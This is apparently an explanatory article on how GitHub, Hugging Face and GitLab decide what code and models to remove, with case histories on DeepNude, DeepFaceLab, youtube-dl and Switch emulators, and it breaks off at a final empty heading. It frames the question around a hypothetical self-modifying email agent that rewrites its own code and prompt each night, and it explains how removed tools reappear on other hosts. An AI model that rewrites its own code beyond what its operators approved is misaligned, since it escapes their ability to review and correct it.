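# How GitHub, Hugging Face and GitLab decide what code and models to remove, and whether they could stop self-modifying agents

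## What code and model hosts are and what they can restrict

GitHub, Hugging Face and GitLab are hosts, online services that store software and AI models for the people who make them and give copies to anyone who asks. GitHub and GitLab hold mostly code. Hugging Face holds mostly models, along with the data that researchers use to train and test them. Each company also decides what it will not store. Since 2019 they have made such decisions about a program that made fake nude pictures, a video downloader, working attack code and a chatbot trained on abusive forum posts. Many of the hosts' written rules came out of these disputes. A newer question is whether a host could stop the spread of self-modifying agents, AI programs that change their own code or instructions and then run the changed version. That depends partly on which parts of the project are stored on the host's machines.

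### Repositories, forks and open weights

A small hypothetical project named inbox-helper is an agent that reads a person's email and drafts replies. It is a few hundred lines of code in four files. The first file holds a loop that sends an email to an AI model, carries out the action given in the model's answer (such as opening an attachment, searching old mail or saving a draft), and repeats until the reply is done. The second file holds the code for those actions, and the third holds the prompt, the written instructions for the model. These three files make up the agent harness, the ordinary software around a model. The fourth file, improve.py, runs once a night. It sends the model the drafts the owner threw away, requests better instructions and code, overwrites the other three files with the result and restarts the program. This makes inbox-helper a modest self-modifying agent.

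The developer keeps the files in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Git, a free program, records that history on the developer's own computer, one saved change (a "commit") at a time. To publish the project, the developer opens a GitHub account, creates an empty repository there and "pushes" to it, which means Git copies the files and their history to GitHub's servers. The project has a public page within seconds. Anyone can then download a copy, called a clone, with one command, normally including the full history. The clone doesn't depend on the original, so if GitHub shut down, someone who had cloned inbox-helper could still run it, look through its earlier versions and upload it somewhere else.

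A fork is also a copy, but it stays on the host. Somebody who wants to adapt inbox-helper for calendars presses a button on its page, and GitHub creates a second repository under that person's account with a link back to the first. The original and all its linked copies make up a fork network. People often fork a repository to contribute to it. They change their own copy, then open a pull request to propose that the original's owner accept the change. The host can also use the links to find copies, but this misses any made without the button, such as when someone clones inbox-helper and pushes it to a fresh repository under a new name.

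None of the four files contains the AI model. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone with good enough hardware can then download and run the model, which is called an open-weight model. One line in inbox-helper names an open-weight model on Hugging Face. On its first run, the program downloads several gigabytes of weights and saves them to the user's disk, and after that the model needs no connection to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) pointed out that people who download models from the site have to run them on their own computing infrastructure. The agent therefore depends on two hosts, and if one host removes its part, the other part stays up. A user who can't get the named model can edit the line and try a different one.

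### Who owns the hosts, and how big they are

Microsoft owns GitHub, the largest of the three. In October 2025 GitHub had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects, and users were creating 230 repositories a minute, according to heise online's *GitHub*. That rate comes to about 120 million a year. AI coding tools have since pushed activity far higher. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March, and GitHub treats that share as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. GitHub also runs some of the code it stores. Its Actions service, which tests and builds users' projects, ran 45.4 billion jobs over the same year.

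On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The applications are small programs that run on the site, many of them demonstrations of models. About $11.9 billion of the price would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining staff, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The sale needs regulators' approval. As of 4 December it had not closed, and the companies were still aiming for the first half of 2027.

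The US Justice Department wants to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department's concern is competition, but ownership could also affect removals. People who download open models need chips to run them, so Nvidia would have a commercial reason to keep models available. Fortune reads the deal partly as a defence of Nvidia's chip business. Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models "from every model builder" and will not require Nvidia hardware. The announcement mentions safety only as one of several things Nvidia could help to improve, and it sets out no policy on removals.

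GitLab is an independent, publicly traded company, and its software has the same name. GitLab's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) reports revenue of $955 million for the fiscal year and 155 customers worth at least $1 million each. The company expects revenue of nearly $1.16 billion the following year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GitLab Q3 2027* (2026). Its public site, GitLab.com, stores code much as GitHub does. Customers can also install GitLab on their own servers, which the filing summary at edgar.tools calls "self-managed", and there is a free tier. The company cannot take down a repository on a self-managed server. Only the operator can, or someone with power over the operator, such as a court or the firm that rents out the machine.

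### From a polite request to a closed account

A host that objects to inbox-helper has options besides leaving it up or deleting it. The table lists measures roughly from mildest to strongest. Hosts differ in which ones they use.

| Measure | What the host does | What a determined person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for changes | Writes to the owner and names what has to go | Download everything until the owner acts |
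| Warning label | Puts a notice of the risk on the project's page | Download as before |
| Login requirement | Shows the project only to people with an account | Open an account |
| Gating | Makes visitors accept conditions or wait for approval before they download | Accept them, or get the files from someone who has |
| Hiding from search | Drops the project from search results and listings | Follow a direct link |
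| Disabling one file | Blocks improve.py, say, and leaves the rest | Use the rest and rewrite the missing part |
| Disabling one repository | Blocks the page and all its files | Use a fork |
| Disabling a fork network | Blocks the original and its linked copies together | Find an unlinked copy |
| Suspending an account | Shuts the owner out and can block all the owner's projects | Get a copy from someone else's account |

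To remove a single file completely, the owner has to delete it from the current version and rewrite the repository's history. Git keeps old versions, so anyone could otherwise still fetch improve.py from the history.

None of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded, because the host cannot delete a clone or disable a set of weights on the stranger's laptop. A takedown, meaning any disabling of access by the host, affects people who arrive later. They may not find inbox-helper, or they may find the code and get an error on the first run because the weights are gone. Earlier users keep what they have and lose only the updates. A host can stop code that runs on its own machines, so when Hugging Face disables an application on its site, the application stops for everyone using it.

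### Legal demands and the host's own rules

Hosts act against a project when they receive a legal demand or when the project breaks their acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may upload or do. A host that refuses a legal demand risks liability. Under its own policy, the host writes the rules, interprets them and chooses the penalty. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* reserve "full discretion" over enforcement, which can mean removing content or suspending or terminating an account, and they point users to an appeal form. The two grounds overlap because the policies also forbid unlawful content and copyright infringement, but the policies go well beyond the law. For example, GitHub bans automated starring, which inflates a project's popularity with fake approval.

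Many of the hard cases under these policies involve dual-use material, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. A password-guessing program can help a thief break into accounts, but it can also help an administrator find weak staff passwords. GitHub bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns already causing technical harm, but only if the content had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". This ban would probably not cover inbox-helper even if a fraudster later used a copy to write scam emails, because its purpose before the abuse was to answer mail. The fraudster would still be breaking GitHub's separate rule against phishing.

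Most copyright removals in the United States follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 512 of the Act gives hosts a safe harbour: they owe no damages for infringing files that users store with them, as long as they meet certain conditions. A host must act promptly once it learns of an infringement or receives a proper notice, must not profit directly from infringement that it could control, and must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A DMCA notice identifies the original work and the offending copy, and its sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a US court. Unless the complainant then sues, the host restores the material between 10 and 14 business days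 after the counter-notice arrives. At no stage does the host have to work out who is right. Since the Act also protects removals made in good faith, obeying a doubtful notice is usually safer than refusing it. (Claims under Section 1201, which concerns tools for bypassing copy protection, fall outside this procedure.)

For most other complaints, American hosts rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating a host as the publisher of what its users post, so a person harmed by a user's upload must generally sue the user. It also protects a host that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. It does not protect hosts from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. Within those limits, a host can leave inbox-helper up or take it down with little risk of a damages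 claim, which is why the companies' own policies matter so much. The protection developed around words and pictures, and it is less settled how far it covers a program that does damage on somebody's computer.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, deals more with procedure. Every host that serves users in the EU must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content, decide on the reports carefully and tell the person who complained what it decided. It must also explain any restriction to the uploader, including demotion in search results. The explanation must cover the facts, the legal ground or house rule that the host relied on, any use of automated tools in the decision, and the ways to challenge it. Platforms larger than a small business must also run an internal complaints system. The Act does not impose a general duty to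 monitor uploads, so a host may lawfully wait for reports.

### What would make a host a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an intermediary so hard to avoid that a restriction there limits what people can obtain or do. For example, in most countries ordinary iPhone owners can't get an app unless it's available to them in Apple's App Store. A code or model host would have that kind of power over self-modifying agents only if four conditions were all met.

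The host must be hard to avoid, which depends less on its size than on how difficult it is to go elsewhere. A project that GitHub removes can no longer reach the 180 million people there, which matters to a developer who wants users and contributors. But an ordinary computer, unlike an iPhone, will run code from any source, and moving inbox-helper to another host takes a new account and one more push.

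The host must also be able to recognise what it is supposed to remove. A person making a copyright complaint gives the address of the offending file, but the host might have to search for self-modifying agents itself, among hundreds of new repositories a minute. Only one short file, which overwrites three others, distinguishes inbox-helper, and plenty of harmless software also updates itself.

Even if a host recognises a project, it might see no reason to restrict it, particularly where no law requires action and the host's owner has a business reason not to act. GitLab sells a service for running AI agents, and paid use of it grew by more than 80% in a single quarter of 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported. A company that sells such a service is unlikely to ban all agents, so any rule would have to target particular kinds.

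Finally, the restriction must be effective, meaning that fewer people can obtain or use the material after the host acts, and for long enough to matter. Restrictions usually fail through displacement, in which removed material reappears on another host or under another name. If GitHub disabled inbox-helper on Monday and twenty people had uploaded their clones by Friday, the takedown might have made the agent easier to find.

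## DeepNude in 2019 and GitHub's later rule on deepfake tools

On 26 June 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude with one click. It worked only on women. Its anonymous creator, who asked to be called Alberto, told the site he had built it on pix2pix, a free algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley, that learns from examples to turn one kind of picture into another. Motherboard's *This horrifying app undresses a photo of any woman with a single click* (2019) describes some convincing fakes, but also complete failures on photographs with odd angles or lighting.

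Alberto withdrew the program the next day, citing overloaded servers and the potential for harm, as Cole (2019) reported in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*. He added, "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web." Within a week, The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reported that hundreds of people were sharing cracked copies, some of which contained malware, and that one chat server devoted to the program had more than 20,000 members. Programmers had fixed bugs and removed the watermark that labelled each picture as fake. Others had reverse-engineered the program and posted the source code on GitHub.

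Like inbox-helper, DeepNude downloaded its model separately after installation. The model came as three files, 2.1 gigabytes in all, from rented Amazon storage that had since gone offline. New users could still run the program because the people sharing copies included the model files.

### A pornography rule applied to code

By 9 July GitHub had disabled several repositories derived from DeepNude. Motherboard reported that the developers of one described it as an unfinished reimplementation based on reverse-engineering the original, and that another held "only the core algorithm, not the user interface". A GitHub spokesperson said the company did not proactively monitor uploads but did investigate abuse reports. GitHub removed the repositories for violating its ban on "posting sexually obscene content", according to the statement reproduced in Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions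 of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019).

GitHub's guideline prohibited pornography but allowed nudity with an educational or artistic purpose. A moderator can apply that rule to pictures by looking at them, but a DeepNude repository could break it without containing any. One Slashdot reader pointed out that the program itself held nothing obscene, and another asked whether GitHub would also delete LibreOffice, a free word processor, since people could write pornography with it. The best reply was that DeepNude's only function was to undress people without their permission. That objection is about consent, which the guideline's text on pornography did not mention.

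Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how hosts govern AI models, conclude that the policy did not clearly separate content, content stored inside a model, and the potential to generate content. The obscenity rule also did little to settle which projects GitHub would remove. Faceswap, a program that puts one person's face on another's body in a video, was already notorious for its use in fake pornography. GitHub appears to have restricted it to logged-in users in 2018 and lifted the restriction in 2019. It never removed Faceswap for obscenity, as it had DeepNude, although people used both to make sexual images of women without their consent.

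### The copies, and the developers' case against removal

The removals did not last. An anonymous Slashdot reader responded to the news by posting a peer-to-peer link to the deleted code. Copies were back on GitHub by mid-July, according to *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* (Alptraum, 2019). Gorwa and Veale still found several there in autumn 2023.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that campaigns against pornography, counted 54 repositories for "nudification" in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024. In a letter to the heads of GitHub and Microsoft, NCOSE (2024) called this a 20% increase, though its own figures give 26%. The letter also complained that DeepNude's original source code was still on the site. It said NCOSE had reported numerous repositories through GitHub's official form in November 2023 and had received only automated replies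 by the following April. If that account is right, GitHub's difficulty was not only in finding the repositories, since NCOSE had already identified many of them for it.

Many developers of such tools think removal is futile anyway. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven men from one open-source deepfake project, including programmers, moderators and users. The researchers also observed the project's chat room and GitHub activity. They chose the project because its leaders had publicly opposed non-consensual pornography, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most.

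Even so, they felt they could do little. Their licence let anyone use the code for any purpose, and they believed they could no longer change the licence. They had discussed a filter to block pornographic output, but anyone with the source code could "just rip it out again". One leader expected a filter to drive users to a fork with no ethical guidelines or moderators. Another participant said that if GitHub deleted the project, everyone would still have the code on their computers.

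These are eleven volunteers' beliefs about their own responsibility, and the researchers caution against generalising to other open-source communities. The history of DeepNude supports the claim that code survives, but not the whole argument, because a host has powers that a developer lacks. The project's leaders couldn't stop somebody from making an unfiltered fork, but GitHub could disable that fork if it had a rule that covered it.

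### Pull request 926

GitHub proposed a rule on deepfake tools on 18 April 2024. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* cited fears of faked videos and robocalls in that year's elections, and several prominent cases of fake sexual images that had prompted lawmakers to draft bills. Under the proposed text, a project could not be "designed for" making non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation with synthetic media, or "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" that people do this. GitHub modelled its approach on its 2021 rules for exploits and malware, which allow security research.

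GitHub consulted its users through a pull request, which is how programmers propose changes to code. An employee, jessephus (2024), opened it as number 926 in the repository where GitHub keeps its policies, and anyone with an account could comment until 20 May. The thread, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, is short, and most of the comments are hostile.

The first commenter asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images of all kinds, and the many programs built around it. A second GitHub employee, mlinksva, answered that general-purpose tools could stay, and that the rule was for tools that were made specifically for intimate imagery or disinformation, or whose developers encouraged those uses. The commenter had already pointed out that people commonly used Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes, so a rule that spared it would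 not prevent them. GitHub's stated goal was only to limit the availability of "tools configured for harm to a mass audience". The rule would make one-click programs harder to find, though a skilled person could still adapt a general tool.

Another user asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else", and suggested that GitHub go after the finished images instead. A third asked why GitHub was singling out AI when it had refused to remove video game cheats, whose only purpose was to spoil other people's play. GitHub replied that it had received the feedback and was making no further policy changes. It gave a fuller answer about "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the trained refusals. mlinksva wrote that these could stay for research unless the project was specifically for generating banned material.

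GitHub adopted the rule on 22 May 2024 as part of its misinformation policy. In September 2025, jessephus (2025) proposed moving it to a separate policy, and GitHub did so on 23 October.

### What the current rule tests

GitHub now applies the rule to "large language models or any other synthetic or manipulated media tools". The rule lists three kinds of banned output: sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Disinformation, which was half of the original proposal, is no longer on the list, but GitHub has a separate policy on it.

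The rule does not define its five verbs, but each is broader than the last. A project is *designed for* a banned use if its developer built it for that purpose. DeepNude would meet this test, since it turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. Developers *encourage* a banned use if they urge people towards it, and *promote* it if they advertise it, for instance by listing "undress anyone" among the features. To *support* it could mean giving practical help, such as answering a user who can't get a fake nude of a colleague to look right. *Suggest in any way* is the broadest, and could cover a sample picture or a link. The verbs are joined by "or", so a project breaks the rule if any one of them applies. The rule does not require proof that the tool has already harmed anyone.

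GitHub judges a project in context, and names these factors:

- how the developer has configured the project;
- how the developer markets it;
- the information in its README (the introductory page that visitors see first) and other documentation;
- the outside sites and resources it links to;
- the kind of support its maintainers give;
- any other facts that make one of the banned uses likely.

Most of the items on this list concern what people say about a program, and only the first is mainly about the program itself. The rule therefore distinguishes between what a tool can do and the purpose its developer presents it as having. People can make the same picture as DeepNude with Stable Diffusion or, if they are skilled, with Photoshop. If GitHub banned every tool with that ability, it would have to remove much of the image software on its site, so it looks for signs of what a tool is meant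 for.

That makes the rule much more effective against some projects than others. The developer of a DeepNude copy can delete every mention of nudity from the README and still break the rule, because the program has no other use. A face-swapping program works equally well on a comedy sketch and a pornographic film, so GitHub can judge it by little except the words and links around the code, which the developer can change in a minute.

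Interpreting those words and links also takes human judgement. A moderator may need to read the documentation, follow the links and see how the maintainers answer questions, which is slow on a site as large as GitHub.

### DeepFaceLab

GitHub's best-documented use of the rule concerned DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program whose main developer goes by iperov. It had been on the site since 2018 and had legitimate users, including video artists and satirists. The project's paper, *DeepFaceLab* (2020), lists the program's purposes as entertainment and supplying high-quality fakes to researchers who build deepfake detectors.

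An older copy of DeepFaceLab's README on GitHub invited users to collect and share sets of face pictures of "any celebrity". It also linked to the Mr. Deepfakes forum, where people learned to use the program. Mr. Deepfakes was then the biggest website for non-consensual deepfake pornography. In 2022 Motherboard found that the site was two clicks away from a popular and harmless series of fake Tom Cruise videos, whose maker credited DeepFaceLab.

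On 21 May 2024, as GitHub was about to adopt the rule, iperov wrote in the pull request that the company was going to remove DeepFaceLab in three days. He argued that removals would push deepfake developers underground and leave detector makers with nothing to train on. He also said he would keep his next face-swapping tool for "VIP customers". An employee replied that GitHub had contacted him "proactively" and hoped he would keep the project public "with a few modifications". From then on, GitHub would expect projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery. The next day iperov reported that the support team had asked him to remove the links to Mr. Deepfakes. He protested that they led only to the forum.

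So GitHub left the face-swapping code alone and objected to the links. It had handled at least one earlier case similarly. According to NCOSE's letter, GitHub suspended a popular interface for Stable Diffusion in late 2022 because the project linked to add-ons for making sexual images of people who looked like minors, and restored it once the links were gone.

It is less clear what happened to DeepFaceLab next. NCOSE announced that GitHub had removed it, both in an update to its campaign page on 11 October 2024 and in its article *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. Yet the project is on GitHub today. According to a notice on the page for iperov's *DeepFaceLab*, the owner archived the project on 13 November 2024, which made it read-only. The README no longer links to Mr. Deepfakes. Ars Technica (2025) noted in May 2025 that anyone could still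 copy the code.

Both accounts may be true, but of different months. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 46,283 stars (users' bookmarks) and 10,383 forks for DeepFaceLab in July 2024. The code had not changed since the previous October, so the links were presumably still there nearly two months after the deadline. GitHub may have disabled the repository between July and October and restored it by mid-November, once iperov had agreed to remove the links. The dates fit that sequence but do not prove it, and NCOSE may have been wrong.

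Other parts of NCOSE's account are less reliable. GitHub had announced the new policy on its blog and taken public comments for a month, but the article describes it as a change that GitHub "quietly made". The article also states that people had used DeepFaceLab's code to make 95% of all deepfakes. The same figure appears as a boast, without a source, in the project's old README, which survives in mrv8x's copy of *DeepFaceLab*. NCOSE takes credit for the rule because GitHub proposed it about a week after the group had put GitHub on its annual "Dirty Dozen List". Pressure from campaigners may well have contributed, but a week is a short time to draft a policy. The group had also asked for much more, including proactive moderation and a ban on all repositories dedicated to AI-generated pornography, whether or not the people shown had consented.

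The changes to the README stopped the GitHub page from directing people to Mr. Deepfakes and probably made DeepFaceLab a little harder to learn, but they did not make the program harder to get. Even a permanent takedown would have had limited effect, because the page only links to the ready-to-run Windows version, which is hosted on file-sharing services outside GitHub. GitHub's rule also applies only to its own site, and deepfake models on Hugging Face come under that company's policy.

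The restrictions also caused problems for people with harmless projects. In January 2025 a nursing-home worker complained in the old pull request that GitHub was disabling face-swap programs. He had used one to put a resident's late husband into a short virtual-reality film, and she had watched it until the headset's battery ran out.

Mr. Deepfakes shut down in May 2025 because of data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider", according to a notice on the site reported in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. The provider, which 404 Media could not identify, affected the site more by withdrawing than GitHub's rule had in a year. But many of the site's members regrouped on the messaging service Telegram, and by then people could make fake nudes without installing anything. Clothoff, a website that makes them from a single uploaded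 photograph, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

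## youtube-dl in 2020 and copyright claims against tools

GitHub wrote its own deepfake rule and can decide how strictly to apply it. It has less freedom with copyright complaints, because a host that wrongly leaves something up may have to pay damages. The complaint that most shaped its procedure concerned youtube-dl, a free program for saving videos from YouTube and many other sites. In October 2020 the American record industry demanded the program's removal, although it contained no music or film. The demand relied partly on Section 1201 of the DMCA, which covers tools for getting past copy protection.

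### Copies and tools

Most DMCA notices allege that a file is a copy of someone else's work. If inbox-helper's developer had pasted in 200 lines from a commercial email program, a moderator could compare the two and see the match. A circumvention claim is about what a program does, so it can apply even if the developer wrote every line. To judge it, the moderator has to determine how another company's protection works, whether the law covers that protection, and whether the program bypasses it.

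Section 1201 bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also bans supplying tools for that purpose, or tools that defeat measures against copying. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of these tests:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention;
- it has only limited commercially significant uses other than circumvention;
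- its supplier markets it for circumvention.

Lawful uses are a weak defence under section 1201 because its second test is whether a tool has uses other than circumvention. A teacher who breaks a DVD's encryption to show a class thirty seconds of a film may well be making fair use of the film, but is still using the program for circumvention. Lawful uses count for a lot more in ordinary copyright law. The Supreme Court let Sony go on selling video recorders in 1984 because people could use them for many lawful purposes, such as recording a programme to watch later.

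Courts have mostly read the law this way. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against publishing a DVD-decryption program and rejected a fair use defence. In 2010 the appeals court that covers California, where GitHub has its headquarters, held that a claim about access controls needs no link to copyright infringement, although another appeals court had required such a link in 2004.

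Every three years, the US government can grant exemptions that let people bypass digital locks, but these don't protect whoever distributes the tools. In the 2024 round, researchers failed to get an exemption for security and safety research on generative AI. The next round is in 2027, according to GitHub's *Developer policy update*.

Section 512's procedure does not cover circumvention tools, so a developer accused under Section 1201 has no clear right to restore the code by counter-notice, and a host can't be sure that the safe harbour protects it. John Bergmayer, legal director of the campaign group Public Knowledge, pointed out in Engadget's *GitHub takes down YouTube video download tools after an RIAA notice* that the record industry's letter was not exactly a DMCA takedown notice.

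### The record industry's notice

The letter came from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), whose members produce or distribute about 85% of the recorded music that Americans legitimately consume. The full copy that sanvit (2020) posted in *youtube-dl removed from GitHub due to DMCA* is dated 23 October 2020. The RIAA listed the main repository, two addresses for the project's web pages and 18 forks. It called the forks a representative sample and asked GitHub to disable the code everywhere on the site.

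The RIAA based one of its arguments on songs named in the code. Like most large programs, youtube-dl came with automated tests, which developers run after a change to check that everything still works. YouTube handles different kinds of video differently, so the tests needed an example of each. They included music videos by Icona Pop, Justin Timberlake (an age-restricted one) and Taylor Swift. The RIAA said these entries suggested that people should copy the songs and showed what the program was for.

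The RIAA's other argument was about a mechanism in YouTube's player that it called a "rolling cipher". A regional court in Hamburg had decided in 2017 that this was an effective technical protection under German law. The RIAA described that law as "materially identical" to Section 1201 and argued that youtube-dl bypassed the same protection.

GitHub disabled the main repository and the forks that same Friday. The Freedom of the Press Foundation objected that youtube-dl was a general tool for saving media, and that many reporters, newsroom developers and archivists relied on it. The takedown also cut the developers off from where they discussed bugs and reviewed each other's changes.

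The takedown did much less to stop people from getting the program. The project's website still offered a recent version, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Takes Down Popular Open Source YouTube-DL Software*. Users kept uploading new copies to GitHub, and one person encoded the source code into pictures for others to share, according to Slashdot's *RIAA's YouTube-DL Takedown Ticks Off Developers and GitHub's CEO*. Someone also opened a pull request containing youtube-dl's history in the repository where GitHub publishes its takedown notices, so anyone with the right address could reach the code there.

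Sergey M., one of youtube-dl's maintainers, said GitHub first offered to restore the project only if he completely removed the code that dealt with the rolling cipher. He could have done that within days, but he called it "an unsatisfactory outcome", according to Wikinews' *GitHub blocks public access to youtube-dl after RIAA issues DMCA notice*.

### The technical reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, represented the maintainers. Its lawyer Mitchell Stoltz answered both arguments in *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020), a letter to GitHub on 15 November.

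Stoltz explained the cipher by describing what an ordinary browser does. When someone opens certain YouTube videos, YouTube sends the browser a small JavaScript program. The browser runs it to calculate a number called "sig", adds that number to the web address of the video stream, and requests the stream, which arrives unencrypted. youtube-dl follows the same steps. It contains no password or secret key, because YouTube sends everything needed to anyone who asks for the video. Stoltz compared this to a door with "say 'friend' and enter" written on it in a foreign language.

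He drew two legal conclusions. First, following YouTube's public instructions could not circumvent an access control, because a federal appeals court had recently held that using a publicly available password does not. Second, the mechanism did not prevent copying, because any program that can run JavaScript can get the stream, whether or not it then saves the video. He contrasted this with DVDs and with Widevine, the encryption that Netflix and other subscription services use. Both need licensed players that contain secret keys, and youtube-dl did not decrypt either.

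The tests that used the songs streamed a few seconds of each video and kept no permanent copy, which Stoltz considered fair use. The maintainers were replacing the songs anyway, hoping to get the repository back.

Stoltz's description of the mechanism is convincing, but his reading of the law is disputable. Under Section 1201, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires "a process" applied with the copyright owner's authority, and the process doesn't have to be secret or difficult. A record company can argue that YouTube authorises browsers, but not downloaders, to run its JavaScript. In 2022 a federal judge in Connecticut accepted much of that argument when he dismissed a lawsuit against the RIAA by Yout, a website for saving YouTube videos. Yout appealed, and GitHub filed a brief urging a narrower reading of the law.

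Disputes over similar measures continue. Techdirt reported that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's Section 1201 suit against SerpAPI, a company that automatically copies Google's search results, but allowed Google to refile it.

GitHub restored youtube-dl on 16 November, a day after the letter. The maintainers had replaced the song tests but kept the signature code, so GitHub had dropped its earlier condition. In its reversal notice, GitHub (2020) rejected the RIAA's claim only for the main repository and promised to restore forks that made "similar changes", so each fork's owner had to make those changes. The following April, one owner was still asking for his copy back and complained that GitHub had ignored his earlier requests, in a counter-notice published by GitHub (2021).

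The main repository is still on GitHub. But record companies sued Uberspace, the small German firm that hosted the project's website, and won in Hamburg in 2023, although by then the site mainly directed people to the code on GitHub.

### GitHub's review and the defence fund

On the day it restored the project, GitHub announced a new procedure for circumvention claims in GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2020). It has these steps:

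1. Engineers examine every credible claim, with help from outside specialists where necessary.
2. Lawyers check whether the claim goes further than the law does.
3. If the answer is still unclear, GitHub leaves the project up.
4. If the claim holds, GitHub contacts the owner, who can dispute it or change the code. It tries again if the owner doesn't answer.
5. Only then does GitHub take the project down, and the owner can still get it restored after making changes.

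Under this procedure, the RIAA's letter would probably have led to a discussion about three test videos while youtube-dl stayed online. EFF praised GitHub for recognising that accusations under Section 1201 are not valid takedown notices under Section 512.

However, GitHub uses the review only for a notice that it can't process on other grounds, such as ordinary copyright infringement or a breach of its acceptable use policies, according to its *Exploring an increase in circumvention claims in our transparency data* (2024). A complainant who alleges both circumvention and copying can therefore succeed on the copying claim alone.

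In 2024, WeMod, whose app lets people cheat in single-player video games, complained to GitHub about a program that unlocked the app's paid features. Van der Sar reports in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that GitHub found too little information to establish a valid circumvention claim but accepted WeMod's other copyright claims.

GitHub also set aside $1 million for a Developer Defense Fund, because a volunteer who gets a letter from a large company's lawyers will often delete the code even if the claim is weak. In 2021 it put the money into a fellowship at Stanford Law School, which it described in a later post with the same main title, *Standing up for developers*. When GitHub tells a developer about a valid claim under Section 1201, it offers free help from the school's intellectual property clinic, which is independent of GitHub. The fellow who runs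 the programme also does research, argues for changes in the law and trains students to represent developers.

The clinic makes it cheaper for developers to dispute a claim in correspondence with GitHub. But $1 million would not cover much of the cost of a lawsuit, in which a developer might have to pay damages as well as legal fees. Nintendo's 2024 lawsuit over an emulator cost the emulator's developers more than $2 million.

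### Nintendo and the Switch emulators

Yuzu was an emulator, a program that lets a computer run software written for another machine. It ran games made for Nintendo's Switch console, and Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, on 26 February 2024.

Yuzu was much more vulnerable to a circumvention claim than youtube-dl. Switch games are encrypted, and Nintendo keeps the keys secret. Yuzu included neither games nor keys, but it decrypted games as it ran them, using keys that its users had extracted from a console or found online. Nintendo argued that this made Yuzu a circumvention tool. It also accused Yuzu of encouraging piracy, and claimed that people had downloaded a new Zelda game more than a million times before its release. Stoltz's distinction between YouTube's public instructions and a system with secret keys would have counted against Yuzu.

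No court decided the point, because within about a week Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million and give up the project. It took down its own repositories, so at first Nintendo did not need GitHub to remove anything. Two months later, Nintendo sent GitHub a notice about the copies, and GitHub disabled a network of 8,535 repositories.

By then another group had relaunched the emulator on GitLab under the name Suyu. They took no donations and told people to supply their own games and keys, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. GitLab removed the project on 21 March 2024. A spokesperson said GitLab had received a DMCA notice from a representative of the rights holder and had followed its standard process, which mirrors the notice and counter-notice steps of Section 512.

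The notice was reportedly based on a claim of circumvention, which those steps do not cover. GitHub's policy would have called for engineers to review the code first, unless GitHub found another ground for removal. GitLab did not mention such a review in its explanation. A review might well have led to the same result, since Suyu decrypted games as Yuzu had.

Suyu's developers moved the code to their own server within days, so GitLab could no longer remove it. They still depended on other companies, and in April the chat service Discord closed the server where they and their users talked.

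Nintendo stopped another Switch emulator, Ryujinx, without involving a host. In October 2024 it contacted the lead developer and offered him an agreement to end the project, and the repositories soon disappeared from GitHub. A rights holder that can find the developer and afford a lawsuit may not need a host to remove the code.

In January 2025 Koji Nishiura, an intellectual property manager at Nintendo, told a conference in Tokyo that emulators were not illegal in themselves but could become illegal if they bypassed a console's encryption. That fits the American cases fairly well, though few hobbyists can afford a lawsuit to find out exactly where a court would draw the line.

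### What GitHub's figures count

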